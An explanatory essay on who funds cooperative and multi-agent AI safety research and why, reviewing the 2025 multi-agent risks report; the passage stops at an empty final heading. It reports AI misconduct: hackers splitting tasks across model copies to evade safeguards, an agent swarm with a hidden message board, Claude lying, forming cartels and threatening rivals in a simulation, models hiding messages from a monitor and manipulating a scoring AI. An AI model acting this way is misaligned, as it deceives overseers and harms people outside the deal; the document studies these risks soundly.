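# How funders support cooperative and multi-agent AI safety

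## Multi-agent AI safety and the organisations that fund it

Multi-agent AI safety is research on harms that arise from interactions among several AI systems, or among AI systems and people. Most AI safety work examines whether a single system does what its developers and users want. Researchers in the multi-agent field point out that systems that pass this test individually can still cause harm together. For instance, pricing programs may learn to keep prices high because this is profitable for all of them, even though no owner told them to collude. A small group of funders, mostly philanthropies, pays for research on such problems, and several of them are closely linked through people and money.

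An AI agent is a system that pursues goals with some autonomy. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A company that sets five agents to work on one piece of software is the principal of all five. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, they have different principals, so the setting is multi-principal. The distinction matters for funding because a company has commercial reasons to make its own agents work well together, while no single party is responsible for how the buyer's and seller's agents interact. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals that several funders issued jointly in 2026, most deployments still have a single principal, and multi-principal deployments are only beginning to appear.

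Agents also differ in how far their interests agree. Two self-driving cars on a narrow road have nearly the same goal, to avoid a collision, while two chess programs have opposite goals. Mixed-motive settings fall between these extremes, as when a buyer and seller both want a deal but at different prices. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive. They add that agents that serve their users faithfully will inherit their users' disagreements. Their report, which sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, is the field's main survey of risks.

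Cooperative AI overlaps with multi-agent AI safety, but the two are not the same. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It lists four abilities needed for cooperation: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. A program that helps two governments find a treaty both can accept would count as cooperative AI, even if nobody thought of it as safety work. Detecting price-fixing among algorithms is multi-agent safety work, but it aims to reduce cooperation. People in the field have not settled where the boundary lies. The essay *Cooperative AI: three things that confused me as a beginner* describes a newcomer who collected definitions before a job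 interview and concluded that researchers did not agree on a single one. Counting grants for "cooperative AI" therefore requires some judgement.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Some funders took up this subject because they regard conflict between very powerful AI systems as one way such suffering could come about.

### Two faithful agents

Hammond and colleagues give the deliberately low-stakes example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose Ana and Ben each have such an assistant, which can book either one table or as many as it can get. If both assistants book one, both people eat somewhere they like. If only one assistant hoards tables, its user can choose any restaurant and the other person gets no table. If both hoard, each gets some tables, but the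 restaurants start charging deposits and fees. The numbers below are invented and measure how good the evening is for each person.

| | Ben's assistant books one | Ben's assistant hoards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant books one | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0, Ben 4 |
| Ana's assistant hoards | Ana 4, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben's assistant books one table, Ana gets 4 if her assistant hoards and 3 if it also books one. If Ben's assistant hoards, Ana gets 1 if her assistant hoards too and nothing if it books one. Hoarding is better for Ana in both cases, so an assistant that serves only her interests will hoard. The same reasoning applies to Ben's assistant, so Ana and Ben get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call a situation with this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only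 its own choice.

Neither assistant disobeyed, misunderstood its user or made a mistake. Aligning each one more closely with its user, or making it better at pursuing that user's interests, would not change anything in the table, so aligning each agent is not enough.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, turn the point into mathematics. In their model each principal has one agent and only the agents act. They measure how much is lost as

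$$\frac{w_\star - w(\sigma)}{w_+ - w_-}$$

where $w_\star$ is the highest average payoff that the players can reach together, $w(\sigma)$ is the average they actually get, $w_+$ is the average if everybody could have their own best outcome at once, and $w_-$ is the average if everybody had their worst. For Ana and Ben this comes to (3 − 1) / (4 − 0), or one half. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come as close to 1 as one likes in a game with two players, two actions each and a single equilibrium, even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always plays its best response. The restaurant table gives a feel for how. Raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 3.99 and lower the payoff for mutual hoarding from 1 to 0.01. The assistants still hoard, and the loss is now 0.995.

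This proof shows that such games exist, but not how often deployed agents will meet one or how much harm they would do if they did. Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations in which the principals tended to do better as the agents became better aligned or more capable, individually and as a group, but they generated the games at random rather than drawing them from real deployments. The example also leaves out that assistants that meet every week can punish hoarding, and that a restaurant can demand a deposit from the start. If the two assistants could bind themselves to one booking each, they would be playing a different game, and Sourbut and colleagues note that agents with better cooperative abilities would not face a true prisoner's dilemma in the first place. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that learning how likely and how severe multi-agent risks are will take new methods of evaluation,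 and that such systems were rare or tightly controlled when they wrote.

### Where the field came from

Computer scientists have simulated interacting agents since the 1970s, and in 1997 Sarit Kraus urged them to study mixed motives as well as pure teamwork. The present field, which focuses on very advanced AI, dates from about 2020. That January, the organisation now called the Center on Long-Term Risk released a research agenda by Jesse Clifton, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Hammond and colleagues describe it as a set of promising research directions more than an account of the risks. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and seven colleagues at Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo, followed in December. Its first draft dates from August 2019, so the two projects were probably under way at the same time. Dafoe and colleagues wanted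 a field with a name and a precise scope, and called it "an independent bet" rather than the union of existing areas. On 4 May 2021, Dafoe and others published a commentary in *Nature*, *Cooperative AI: Machines must learn to find common ground*, which also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. In *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, the foundation credits two papers that Graepel co-wrote with launching the field. Clifton's agenda is not one of them, though Clifton later became a trustee of the foundation.

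### The funders

The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a single donor, the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures. It calls itself a "grantmaking and research organisation" in a job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026). The funder's research director, Lewis Hammond, helped write two of the field's basic texts, as lead author of the 2025 report on multi-agent risks and co-author of the paper on delegation games. The foundation had no chief executive for its first five years. Its first, Brigit Goebelbecker from the UK AI Security Institute, is due to start in October 2026, according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026).

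Macroscopic Ventures started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to the entry *Polaris Ventures* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. It had taken its present name by March 2025. It makes grants, invests and does some research into its own priorities. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists the first two large funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic among its past investments.

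The Center on Long-Term Risk is the oldest of the group. It opened in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and changed its name in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. It is mainly a research institute, set up to address s-risks, but it also supports other people's work through its CLR Fund. Its money comes from donors and from other funders in this list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it over $1.2 million by June 2022, and Macroscopic has also made grants to it. The center thanks the Cooperative AI Foundation in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) for supporting one strand of its experiments. Clifton ran the center until January 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation now lists him as a trustee and a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, so he sits on the board of a charity that his employer endowed.

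Multi-agent safety is a small part of what the larger funders do. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants and advises donors. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By its own count, it has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It works closely with Good Ventures, though other donors supply a growing amount of the money.

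The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a grantmaker whose principal donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences, the research philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds academic work and handles operations for the 2026 joint call. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), unlike the others, spends British public money. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) connects the joint call to existing programmes at Schmidt Sciences, which funds work on trustworthy AI and AI agents, and at ARIA, whose Scaling Trust programme concerns coordination among agents in digital and physical settings. Google DeepMind and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, are also partners in the call.

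### What the evidence about a funder can show

Funders publish several kinds of document, each covering different questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog, for example, separately lists a strategy from July 2024, an impact report from March 2025 and a record of grants from April 2026.

A strategy document shows what a funder's leaders meant to do and how they wanted donors and applicants to see them. A call for proposals is firmer evidence of intent, because the funder has at least invited particular work and limited its cost, but it comes before any applicants are chosen. The partners in the 2026 call promised decisions in the autumn, and until they publish awards, the call is evidence only of intent. Planned and actual spending can differ widely. Macroscopic's profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, mentions deploying up to $100 million a year, whereas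 the EA Forum entry puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million. The figures are compatible, since the larger one is a ceiling and includes investments, but a reader who took the profile as a record of grants would greatly overestimate them.

Grant lists show who received money and usually how much, but they give less detail about what it was for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables describe a number of large grants only as "general support", which doesn't show how much of a recipient's multi-agent work, if it does any, the grant covered. Adding up different funders' lists also counts some money twice. For example, Macroscopic funds both the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the Foundation has also funded the Center.

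Papers and software show that funded people produced something, and one can judge whether the results are any good. A grant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is harder to measure. The Cooperative AI Foundation rightly asks before it funds work whether the work is likely to be done anyway, but its answer at that stage is a forecast. Impact is also hard to judge afterwards. In the paper on delegation games, Sourbut thanks an Oxford doctoral programme and Good Ventures for their support, and Hammond thanks a British research council for his studentship. The paper might well exist even if any one of the three had declined. A funder's own impact report can describe such outputs, but the people who write it have an interest in the answer. Comparing funded projects with what narrowly rejected applicants went on to do would give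 a better estimate.

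## The reasons funders give

Funders support multi-agent safety for different reasons. The Cooperative AI Foundation is concerned about the harm that individually safe systems can do together, and the Center on Long-Term Risk about the suffering that conflict between powerful systems could cause. The partners in the 2026 joint call focus on problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve. A donor who finds s-risks too speculative can therefore reject the center's argument and still accept the foundation's.

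### The Cooperative AI Foundation's argument

In its strategy for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation makes three claims. AI systems that are perfectly safe on their own may still contribute to harm when they interact. Only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research capacity goes into understanding and improving those interactions. And AI could help people cooperate on problems such as war and climate change, where they now often fail.

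The restaurant example and the proof by Sourbut and colleagues show that safe systems can do harm together, but real cases are harder to find. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026), a research strategist at the foundation, argues that a group of agents often lacks the safety properties of its members. In his clearest case, a hacking group got past the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude by splitting an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of the model. The hackers had bad intentions, though, so this was misuse rather than an accident among faithful agents. Anderson also discusses a swarm of agents from the AI company OpenAI that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks an agent was unlikely to find the swarm's hidden message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. So the agents were probably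 not perfectly safe alone. The two cases support a more modest claim, that a group can do damage which checks on each member fail to prevent, and this is enough to justify some research.

The foundation gives no figure for its "tiny fraction". Anderson offers a rough check from system cards, the testing reports developers release with their models. He finds only one multi-agent test in them, apart from some basic evaluations for Anthropic's Opus 5. Google DeepMind also says that most safety evaluations test models in isolation. Both observations concern testing by developers, which is only part of research worldwide. A small share could also be appropriate if, as some critics hold, researchers should learn to align single systems first.

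The claim about human cooperation concerns a benefit that people might miss. The foundation thinks AI assistants could handle more information, and more conflicting preferences, than people can when they negotiate unaided. The grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) listed in July 2025 include $213,707 to Harvard University for AI that supports negotiators in humanitarian crises. But the joint call, which the foundation helped to write, excludes work whose main aim is to help humans cooperate with one another, so the foundation's own grants would have better suited a donor who cares mostly about better treaties.

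### The Center on Long-Term Risk's argument

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) writes in *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* that some of the largest s-risks, in expectation, involve agents deliberately causing great suffering. It believes that one of the most promising ways to reduce these risks is to make transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, more cooperative by design. It also believes that more cooperative systems would be valuable to everyone who cares about the long-run future, whether or not they share its focus on suffering.

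An AI system that is indifferent to people might kill or ignore them, but it gains nothing from their pain. Threats can give it a reason to cause suffering on purpose. If it wants something from a compassionate opponent, it can threaten whatever the opponent cares about. Both superpowers made threats during the Cold War, though neither wanted the destruction they threatened. An AI system may also have to carry out some threats to make later ones credible.

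A good objection to this is that when a conflict destroys things both sides value, there should be a settlement that both prefer, and agents clever enough to wage the conflict should be clever enough to find it. If that is right, conflict needs a special explanation. The agents might not see the destruction as a loss, for instance because they are spiteful and want the other side to lose. Or they might lack an ability that the settlement requires, such as making a promise the other side can trust. The center's case for funding depends on how likely such failures are among very advanced systems, which nobody can observe yet. A large enough harm can outweigh a small probability in an expected-value calculation, but the answer then depends heavily on a probability that researchers can only guess.

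The Center on Long-Term Risk's main proposal for changing how AI systems are designed is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. Suppose two armies agree to accept the result of a simulated battle instead of fighting. If the simulation is accurate and both keep their word, the side that would have won still wins, and nobody dies. According to the center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its staff have begun to draft policies that would make AI companies' systems more likely to bargain in this way.

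The same review gives some reason to doubt the claim that cooperativeness is good for everybody. The center's staff are studying when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, and they are building tools to judge whether their own projects would reduce s-risks or make things worse. This is sensible, but it means that whether the work is beneficial is now partly a research question. People who worry mainly about human extinction may also find research on conflict useful but give priority to research on systems that are indifferent to humans, because they expect more from it.

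### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The Cooperative AI Foundation says three tests guide what it supports. Importance is whether a research area is likely to contribute to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Neglectedness is whether the work is likely to happen anyway, and tractability is whether the area lends itself to progress. The foundation took the tests from other philanthropies and still teaches them. Its *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026) praises the winning student team for applying them.

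The foundation puts the tests as questions, but people who compare causes often write them as a product:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The intermediate units cancel, so the formula is true by definition. It is useful because a donor can estimate each factor separately.

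In an example with invented figures, one field spends $5 million a year, another spends $200 million, and a donor has $1 million to give. The gift would increase the small field's resources by 20% and the large field's by 0.5%. Suppose that in both fields a 10% increase in resources solves another 1% of the problem, and that each 1% solved does 100 units of good. The gift would then solve 2% of the problem in the small field, doing 200 units of good, and 0.05% in the large field, doing 5 units. The same money would do forty times as much good in the small field purely because that field is smaller.

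The large field could still be the better choice if its problem is important enough. But even if each 1% solved there did 1,000 units of good instead of 100, the gift would do only 50 units, a quarter of what it does in the small field.

The example so far assumes that money can be turned into good research. But small fields often have few trained researchers, some of whom may already have all the funding they can use. Suppose that only a quarter of the donor's million reaches good projects in the small field. The useful increase is then 5%, and the gift solves 0.5% of the problem and does 50 units of good, the same as in the large field. The Cooperative AI Foundation has had trouble finding good projects to fund. It committed less than half of its 2024 grant budget because it received too few strong proposals, according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. An early grant may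 also pay for things this calculation leaves out, such as training people who will later write good proposals. That would make the small field look better again, though only after some years.

The foundation also judges neglectedness differently from the formula, whose last factor compares a gift with what a field spends now. The foundation asks what would happen without its support. If several research groups are competing to solve a problem, the foundation gives it low priority, however important it is, because one of them will probably succeed anyway. A field with very little money today is neglected according to the formula, but if companies are about to invest heavily in it, a charity's grant may make almost no difference. Multi-agent AI could be in this position, so the joint call's claim about market forces matters a great deal.

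### Abilities that serve good and bad ends

Dafoe and his co-authors founded the field partly to give machines the abilities they need to cooperate. But the same abilities can also be misused. An agent that understands what others want can look for a deal that suits everyone, but it can also look for the lie they are most likely to believe.

Commitment works in a similar way. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's restaurant assistants can bind themselves in advance and can pay each other in the units of the earlier table. If each assistant commits to booking one table provided that the other does the same, Ana and Ben get 3 each instead of 1. But Ana's assistant could instead commit to hoarding unless Ben's assistant both books one table and pays 1.5. Ben gets 1.5 if his assistant gives in and at most 1 if it refuses, so it gives in and Ana gets 4.5. Ben's assistant could make the same demand of Ana's,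 so each has a reason to commit first. If both make this commitment at the same moment, neither can back down, so both hoard and Ana and Ben get 1 each. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk call this a commitment race. When the stakes are higher, an agent can use the same ability to make a credible threat of violence.

In *7 Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online course, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that the ability to punish can also serve safety or harm, since norms collapse if nobody can punish those who break them, but extortion depends on punishment too. It says the same of essentially every ability to influence others, and adds that a misaligned system would be much more dangerous if it had strong abilities of this kind. This leads to an objection to funding the field at all, which is that a charity paying to make AI systems better at cooperating may also be making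 them better at manipulation.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's answer is differential progress. In its statement of principles, the foundation says it wants to advance abilities that raise welfare across a wide range of situations faster than abilities that also serve deception, manipulation or coercion. The course compares this with inventing seat belts before fast cars. The idea is nearly as old as the foundation, whose *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) included a seminar by Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin on how to measure differential progress.

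A member of the foundation's staff replied more directly in a personal essay, *Cooperative AI: three things that confused me as a beginner*. She wrote that the list of abilities had first sounded dangerous to her, and agreed that they potentially are. But she argued that people outside cooperative AI are developing these abilities anyway, and that the field should study them and find ways to promote their good uses.

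If the first half of her reply is right and developers will produce agents that understand others and keep commitments regardless, the foundation's grants to build such agents are likely to add little harm but also little benefit. The case for funding then has to rest on making good uses more likely, which is only possible if funders can tell good uses from bad and favour the good ones. The foundation says in its course that there is no clear answer yet on what that would look like in cooperative AI. For now, it advises researchers to consider the risks at each decision and to ask safety-minded colleagues before they publish.

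*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which language models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. If general progress makes models better strategists without making them more cooperative, somebody has to work on cooperation specifically. But in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli warns that such toy experiments do not provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. She notes that current models react strongly to how a question is framed, and that the classic games are probably in their training data.

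### Do the foundation's rules follow its reply?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave high priority to evaluating both capabilities, meaning what a system can do, and propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The distinction is useful because two agents may be equally able to deceive while only one tends to do it. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation asks applicants for rigorous arguments about whether a given ability is desirable at all, and says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and measures that separate desirable uses from undesirable ones. It also invites research on whether differential progress, which it uses to defend its own work, is possible.

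These are preferences, so an applicant who wanted to build a more persuasive negotiator could in principle still have applied. The 2026 joint call is stricter. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners exclude work that mainly increases the abilities of AI agents, explicitly including general cooperative abilities, unless it has a clear safety motive. A project is out of scope if its main result is a system that performs better and the safety analysis is secondary, however the applicants describe it. This rule is quite different from the founding ambition to equip machines to cooperate.

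The grants published in July 2025 mostly fit the reply. The foundation gave 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University for ways to measure AI systems' ability to coerce, and £74,344 to Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk for research on how models acquire goals such as spite. Neither project needs to make a system more capable. The $150,974 grant to Eugene Vinitsky at New York University is a harder case. It funds agents that quickly learn the norms and preferences of unfamiliar partners, which can also help them exploit those partners. The project does include safeguards of a sort, since Vinitsky planned to test whether his agents resist exploitation and form stable coalitions that are good for their members. It began in 2024, so the foundation probably chose it under its earlier, broader guidelines. The public list leaves out rejected applications, so an outsider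 can't tell whether the foundation has ever turned one down over concern about dual use.

### What companies would pay for

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners in the 2026 call expect market forces to solve some multi-agent problems but not others. One of their criteria is whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes a commercial solution unlikely. The foundation used a looser version in its 2025 call, where it told applicants that it was unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents.

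Invented figures can illustrate the economic reasoning. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would save each of ten companies $1 million. Together the companies would gain $8 million, but a company that bought it alone would lose $1 million, so each would prefer to wait for someone else to pay. Companies sometimes solve such cooperation problems by sharing costs, so the example shows only that a funding gap is possible.

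Companies have the clearest reason to pay when one of them runs all the agents. Anderson writes that developers already train agents to work under the direction of another agent, and he expects developers to do more of this as they prepare for larger tasks. The partners in the joint call therefore exclude solutions that depend on a single party controlling every agent. But in each of the three recent incidents that Anderson discusses, a single organisation seems to have been running the agents, and outsiders were the targets. A company has less reason to prevent damage to outsiders than to itself. Lawsuits and bad publicity narrow the difference, but they probably don't remove it.

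Companies will also pay to stop other people's agents from cheating theirs, because few customers want an agent that anyone can cheat. This does not necessarily make the market as a whole safer. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training together with other training specific to business, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for a later model, Opus 4.8. Commercial pressure therefore helped to create the problem, but the company also fixed it once a test had revealed it, which suggests that paying for tests may be one of the more useful things a philanthropist can do.

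The market-failure argument is strongest for collusion. When pricing agents collude, buyers pay higher prices. A seller has no commercial reason to buy a tool that would detect its own cartel, unless the law makes collusion unprofitable. Buyers would benefit from such a tool, but each loses only a little to collusion and so has little reason to fund one. Competition authorities might pay for it, however, so the market failure alone does not show that charitable funding is needed.

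The case for funding work on shared infrastructure is more mixed. Agents from different companies need common protocols, such as A2A, to exchange messages, and companies build them quickly because every new user makes a protocol more valuable to the rest. The partners in the joint call say that companies tend to put usefulness before security in these protocols, which will be hard to replace once everyone depends on them. The partners therefore prefer testing and strengthening existing protocols to designing new ones, which they consider less tractable. Companies will probably deal with common kinds of fraud themselves, since a protocol with a reputation for fraud would lose users. They have less reason to prepare for a rare failure that spreads across many platforms, because no single platform would suffer most of the damage.

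Much the same is true of testing how different developers' agents behave together. Such tests would need models from rival companies, and everyone could use the results, including those who paid nothing. Google DeepMind says that no lab can solve multi-agent safety alone. But it is also helping to pay for the call, which complicates the argument that the market supposedly neglects this work. Perhaps a company will pay through a joint fund for work it would not fund alone. In that case, how much the philanthropic partners add depends on what Google would have spent without them.

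## The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

On 19 February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, its first technical report. The project began in 2023 after talks with what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and the report has 44 authors. According to the foundation's *New Report* (2025), the aim was to give researchers something to build on and to guide policymakers.

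Hammond and colleagues cover only risks that are new or substantially different when several AI agents are involved, so they do not discuss how to align a single system with its user. They also leave out nearly all the benefits of multi-agent systems. A funder can therefore use the report to learn what might go wrong when agents interact, but not to decide whether these risks matter more than other risks from AI.

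### Three failure modes from two questions

The three failure modes follow from whether the agents in a group have the same goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

| | We want cooperation | We do not want cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have the same goal | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| The agents have different goals | Conflict | Collusion |

Agents have the same goal, in the strict sense used here, only if they agree on which outcome is best. Two runners who both want the gold medal have different goals, because each prefers a different winner. Members of a relay team come closer to sharing a goal, since they win or lose together. Agents with the same goal miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the best outcome. If half the drivers in a town keep left and half keep right, there will be crashes even though everyone wants to avoid them.

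Conflict is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that the agents could improve for at least one of them without making another worse off. When both restaurant assistants hoard tables, Ana and Ben get 1 each when they could have had 3 each, so this counts as conflict even if nobody has quarrelled. If only Ana's assistant hoards, Ana gets 4 and Ben gets nothing. This is unfair to Ben, but it is not conflict under the definition because every other outcome is worse for Ana. The table omits completely opposed goals because they cannot produce conflict in this sense. Two chess players, for example, cannot both gain from cooperating, so they cannot fail to cooperate.

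Collusion usually involves agents with different goals, such as sellers who ought to compete on price, but it can also involve agents with the same goal. Several AI safety proposals have one model check another's work, and they fail if the two models collude against the people who rely on the check.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues then describe seven conditions that make such failures more likely, whatever the agents' goals happen to be.

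Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something relevant that another does not. A buyer can't take the owner's word that a used car is good, so even when it is, a sale that both want may fall through. Agents can also exploit what others don't know. Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained a trading agent to maximise its profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark that other traders used to judge the market.

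Network effects depend on how agents are connected. Gu and colleagues (2024) found that, in simulations of up to a million agents, one doctored image could spread through routine exchanges until it had compromised every agent. The number of steps this took grew logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of compromised agents doubled every round, for instance, it would reach a million in 20 rounds.

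Selection pressures favour some traits over others, both in training and when developers and users decide which agents to keep. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had generations of language models play a repeated game in which later models could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Google's Gemini often cooperated less than 60% of the time.

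Destabilising dynamics appear when agents keep reacting to one another. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon adjusted to each other's prices until they were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

Commitment and trust can help or harm, since the restaurant assistants could use binding promises either for a fair deal or for extortion. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was supposed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one. It strengthened deterrence but left little chance to correct a mistake.

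Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that each just filter unwanted posts or keep users engaged, but together shift the political views of the whole population. They acknowledge that this part is speculative. Emergent agency is the only risk factor for which they give no case study, because they knew of no example among advanced AI agents that was an obvious risk.

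Multi-agent security covers the new attacks that groups of agents make possible and the new targets they offer. Jones and colleagues (2024) split harmful programming tasks between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker model that does not. The pair produced insecure code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for single models.

The report points out that the risk factors overlap. The doctored image, for example, is both a security problem and a network effect, so anyone who sorts grants by risk factor will have to count some twice.

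### Evidence from real events and earlier experiments

The report contains thirteen case studies. Three concern real events, seven come from earlier experiments, and the authors carried out the other three themselves.

The best real-world evidence comes from the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% in markets with any competition, and by 28% in markets with exactly two sellers. This pattern fits collusion, since two sellers can coordinate more easily than five. Hammond and colleagues think it strongly suggests that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. If so, fairly simple programs can learn to raise prices together without being told to. Language models can also communicate with each other, and we can't tell from the petrol data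 whether that would make collusion more common or only easier to detect.

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Researchers later concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to this "flash crash" by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. The crash is good evidence that automated agents can do damage faster than people can react. It is also evidence that a crude safeguard can be useful, since a temporary halt to trading gave people time to step in.

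The case study on Dead Hand is weaker. It describes a danger that never materialised. Hammond and colleagues add an accident from 2003, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. The failure involved one automated system and its operators, so it is hardly evidence about interactions among AI agents.

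The earlier experiments use more modern agents, but in artificial settings. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models in groups that shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced models, the shared resource survived in only 54% of cases. Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave models control of eight simulated countries, and all five models they tried escalated conflicts in some form, even from a neutral start. Both results show that a model can seem helpful in conversation and still manage a common resource or a crisis badly. They are weaker evidence about real deployments, where laws, reputations and human supervisors also limit what agents do.

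Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked one model to pass a hidden message to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The researchers told the models to hide the message, so the experiment measured what they could do rather than what they tend to do. The improvement across generations matters more than the 26% because it suggests that secret cooperation gets easier as models improve, though three models from one developer are weak evidence of a trend.

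### The authors' own experiments

Hammond and colleagues ran new experiments when they could find no suitable event or existing result. In one, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. Drivers must move right for an emergency vehicle under the American rules and left under the Indian rules. The models then controlled two cars on a two-lane road while an ambulance approached from behind. GPT-4 Vision described each scene to them in words, and each model chose an action, such as changing lanes or keeping its speed. The researchers counted a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

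The specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while a pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The difference is far too large to be chance, but it is not very surprising, since the two cars had learned opposite rules and had no opportunity to agree on one. The experiment shows that two agents can each follow a sensible convention and still get in each other's way, but not how often this will happen on real roads, where a car can find out which country it is in. The report calls it a simple experiment that may not reflect real cases with complex sensors and continuous control.

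For another experiment, they collected 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 tried to answer the original questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. About 96% were correct at first, and fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite.

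Suppose that every rewrite preserves the same share $r$ of the answers that could still be found. Then a fall to 60% after eight rewrites means that

$$0.96 \times r^8 = 0.60, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 0.94.$$

Each rewrite would lose only about 6% of what was left. An editor who checked one rewrite might well find that loss acceptable, which is why Hammond and colleagues think testing single systems is not enough.

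The case study's title overstates the experiment's results by referring to evidence that networks spread "falsities and bias". A question counts as wrongly answered if the rewritten article either contains a false statement or just omits the fact, and a short, funny version for teenagers will omit a lot. The experiment also did not measure bias, for which the case study relies on a similar study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023). It did not compare the models with human editors, who lose facts too.

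In the third experiment, a model that had learned about weaknesses in other models sometimes tried to manipulate an AI system scoring its work, although nobody had told it to.

All these experiments used models that are several generations old. Newer models would probably preserve more facts, but the losses would still compound. A model that kept 99% of the facts at each step would lose about 8% after eight rewrites and about 40% after fifty. Better models would therefore allow longer chains before the same problem appeared, and people may well build them.

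### What the authors recommend

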